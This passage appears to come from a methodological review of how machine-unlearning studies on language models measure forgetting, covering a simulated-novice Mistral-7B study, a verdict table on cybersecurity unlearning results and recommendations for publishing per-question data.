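The strongest baseline comes from education research. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) wanted to create an AI "student" that a human could teach. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to forget Python programming, using up to 903 multiple-choice questions, and tested it on 730 others covering the same concepts. The base model scored about 85%. After unlearning, average accuracy over five random seeds was about 75% with the smallest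 forget set and below 50% with the two largest.

The researchers say this decline is not due to randomness or evaluation variance. If the scores come from the 730 test questions, they are right. The interval is about 6 to 14 points for the 10-point drop and about 31 to 39 for the 35-point drop. Variation between seeds doesn't undermine the result either. With five seeds, the 10-point drop would be significant unless the standard deviation between seeds exceeded about 8 points, and the 35-point drop would be significant unless it exceeded about 28.

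However, one of their arguments for this is weak. They point out that the base model's accuracy stays near 85% at every level of unlearning, but nobody changed the base model, so this is the same measurement repeated.

The paper also interprets the steady decline as progressive loss of the targeted knowledge, but ruling out noise doesn't establish that. The largest forget set has five times as many questions as the smallest, and the model trained on each set for 20 epochs (full passes through the data). The largest set therefore involved about five times as much training on forget questions, which could also cause more general damage. The paper doesn't report accuracy on concepts the model was meant to keep. All 251 questions about those concepts were used in the retain training, so a fair control would require holding some back. Holding back about 125 would be enough to measure the drop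 in accuracy on those concepts to within roughly 9 points, which could distinguish a 35-point targeted loss from general damage.

The training method is another reason for caution. It replaced each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones, so the model may have learned to give wrong answers while still able to recognise right ones.

Much of the knowledge seems to remain. If each question has four options, a score of 50% corresponds to knowing a third of the answers, compared with 80% at the start. That suits a simulated novice, who should know something. Song, Guo and Lin don't claim permanent removal. When they retrained the model on the forgotten questions, its accuracy partly recovered. Some of that recovery may be new learning, since even a model that had never known Python would learn something from hundreds of questions about it.

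### The verdicts

| Result | Did the score fall? | Was the fall targeted? | Does little remain? | Is the knowledge gone? | Missing figure that could change a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD-IT, Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | Yes, by 14–20 points | Yes, compared with general knowledge; unknown for nearby subjects | Plausible, with an upper bound of 4–6% of answers | No, it stays in the parameters | Score on questions not used for tuning; MMLU by subject |
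| Null-space projection, Phi-1.5, cybersecurity | Yes, by 2–8 points | Not shown | In absolute terms, but perhaps over half of a small baseline | No, the adapters are removable | Score after a sham run |
| Gradient difference, OLMo, 50 open questions | Probably | Not shown | Unknown | Not shown, and other tests point against it | Likelihoods on control questions |
| Simulated student, Mistral-7B, Python | Yes, by about 35 points or more at the strongest setting | Not shown | No, up to a third of answers | Not claimed | Accuracy on held-out questions about retained concepts |

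### What a paper should publish

Researchers could fill most of these gaps by publishing one file with a row for each question, listing the correct option and the probability of every option before and after unlearning. Readers could then count how many answers changed in each direction, measure how often the model picks each letter, and recalculate the drop in score for any subset of questions.

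Such a file would also expose simple mistakes. In a supplementary test by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B starts at 47.2% on biology and 70.8% on cybersecurity. The other three models in the paper all score higher on biology than on cybersecurity, so the two numbers are probably swapped. If they are, the biology drop is 39.2 points rather than 15.6.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* reports accuracy for each question, sorted by how much an attack restored it. One of the two most affected questions asks what the "-max_len" flag does in a testing tool, and the answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Readers can see from the list that this question needs little knowledge of cybersecurity.

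Counting how often a model picks each answer can show behaviour that an accuracy score doesn't. *Leak@k* added a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions that let the model say it didn't know the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, a model unlearned with RMU 62.5%, and one unlearned with NPO 94.2%. On the ordinary four-option test, declining to answer would look the same as guessing. The file should also state whether the evaluator scored letters or full answers, because Feng and colleagues found that this choice can change the conclusion.

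*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* reports a wide spread between training seeds, so researchers should publish these results for several runs, and for different base models if they are recommending a method. If they publish only aggregate scores, nobody can work out the variation between seeds later. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* does not estimate it for its baselines for this reason. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* reports the spread for both forgotten and retained knowledge. On one model, the overlap with correct answers was 0.027 ± 0.005 for the forget set and 0.794 ± 0.008 for the retain set.

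Papers need to report control results in the same detail as forget results, giving the model's answer to each question before and after removal, on a neighbouring subject as well as on general knowledge. Answers from a sham run can go in one more column of the same file.

Finally, the paper should state how the researchers chose the questions, which ones they discarded and why, whether they used the base model's answers to decide, and which questions they used to tune settings or decide when to stop training. The file should also include the discarded questions, marked as such, so readers can check whether leaving them out changed the result. If the questions are private or hazardous, researchers can replace the text of each with an identifying number and still publish everything needed to recalculate the drop.
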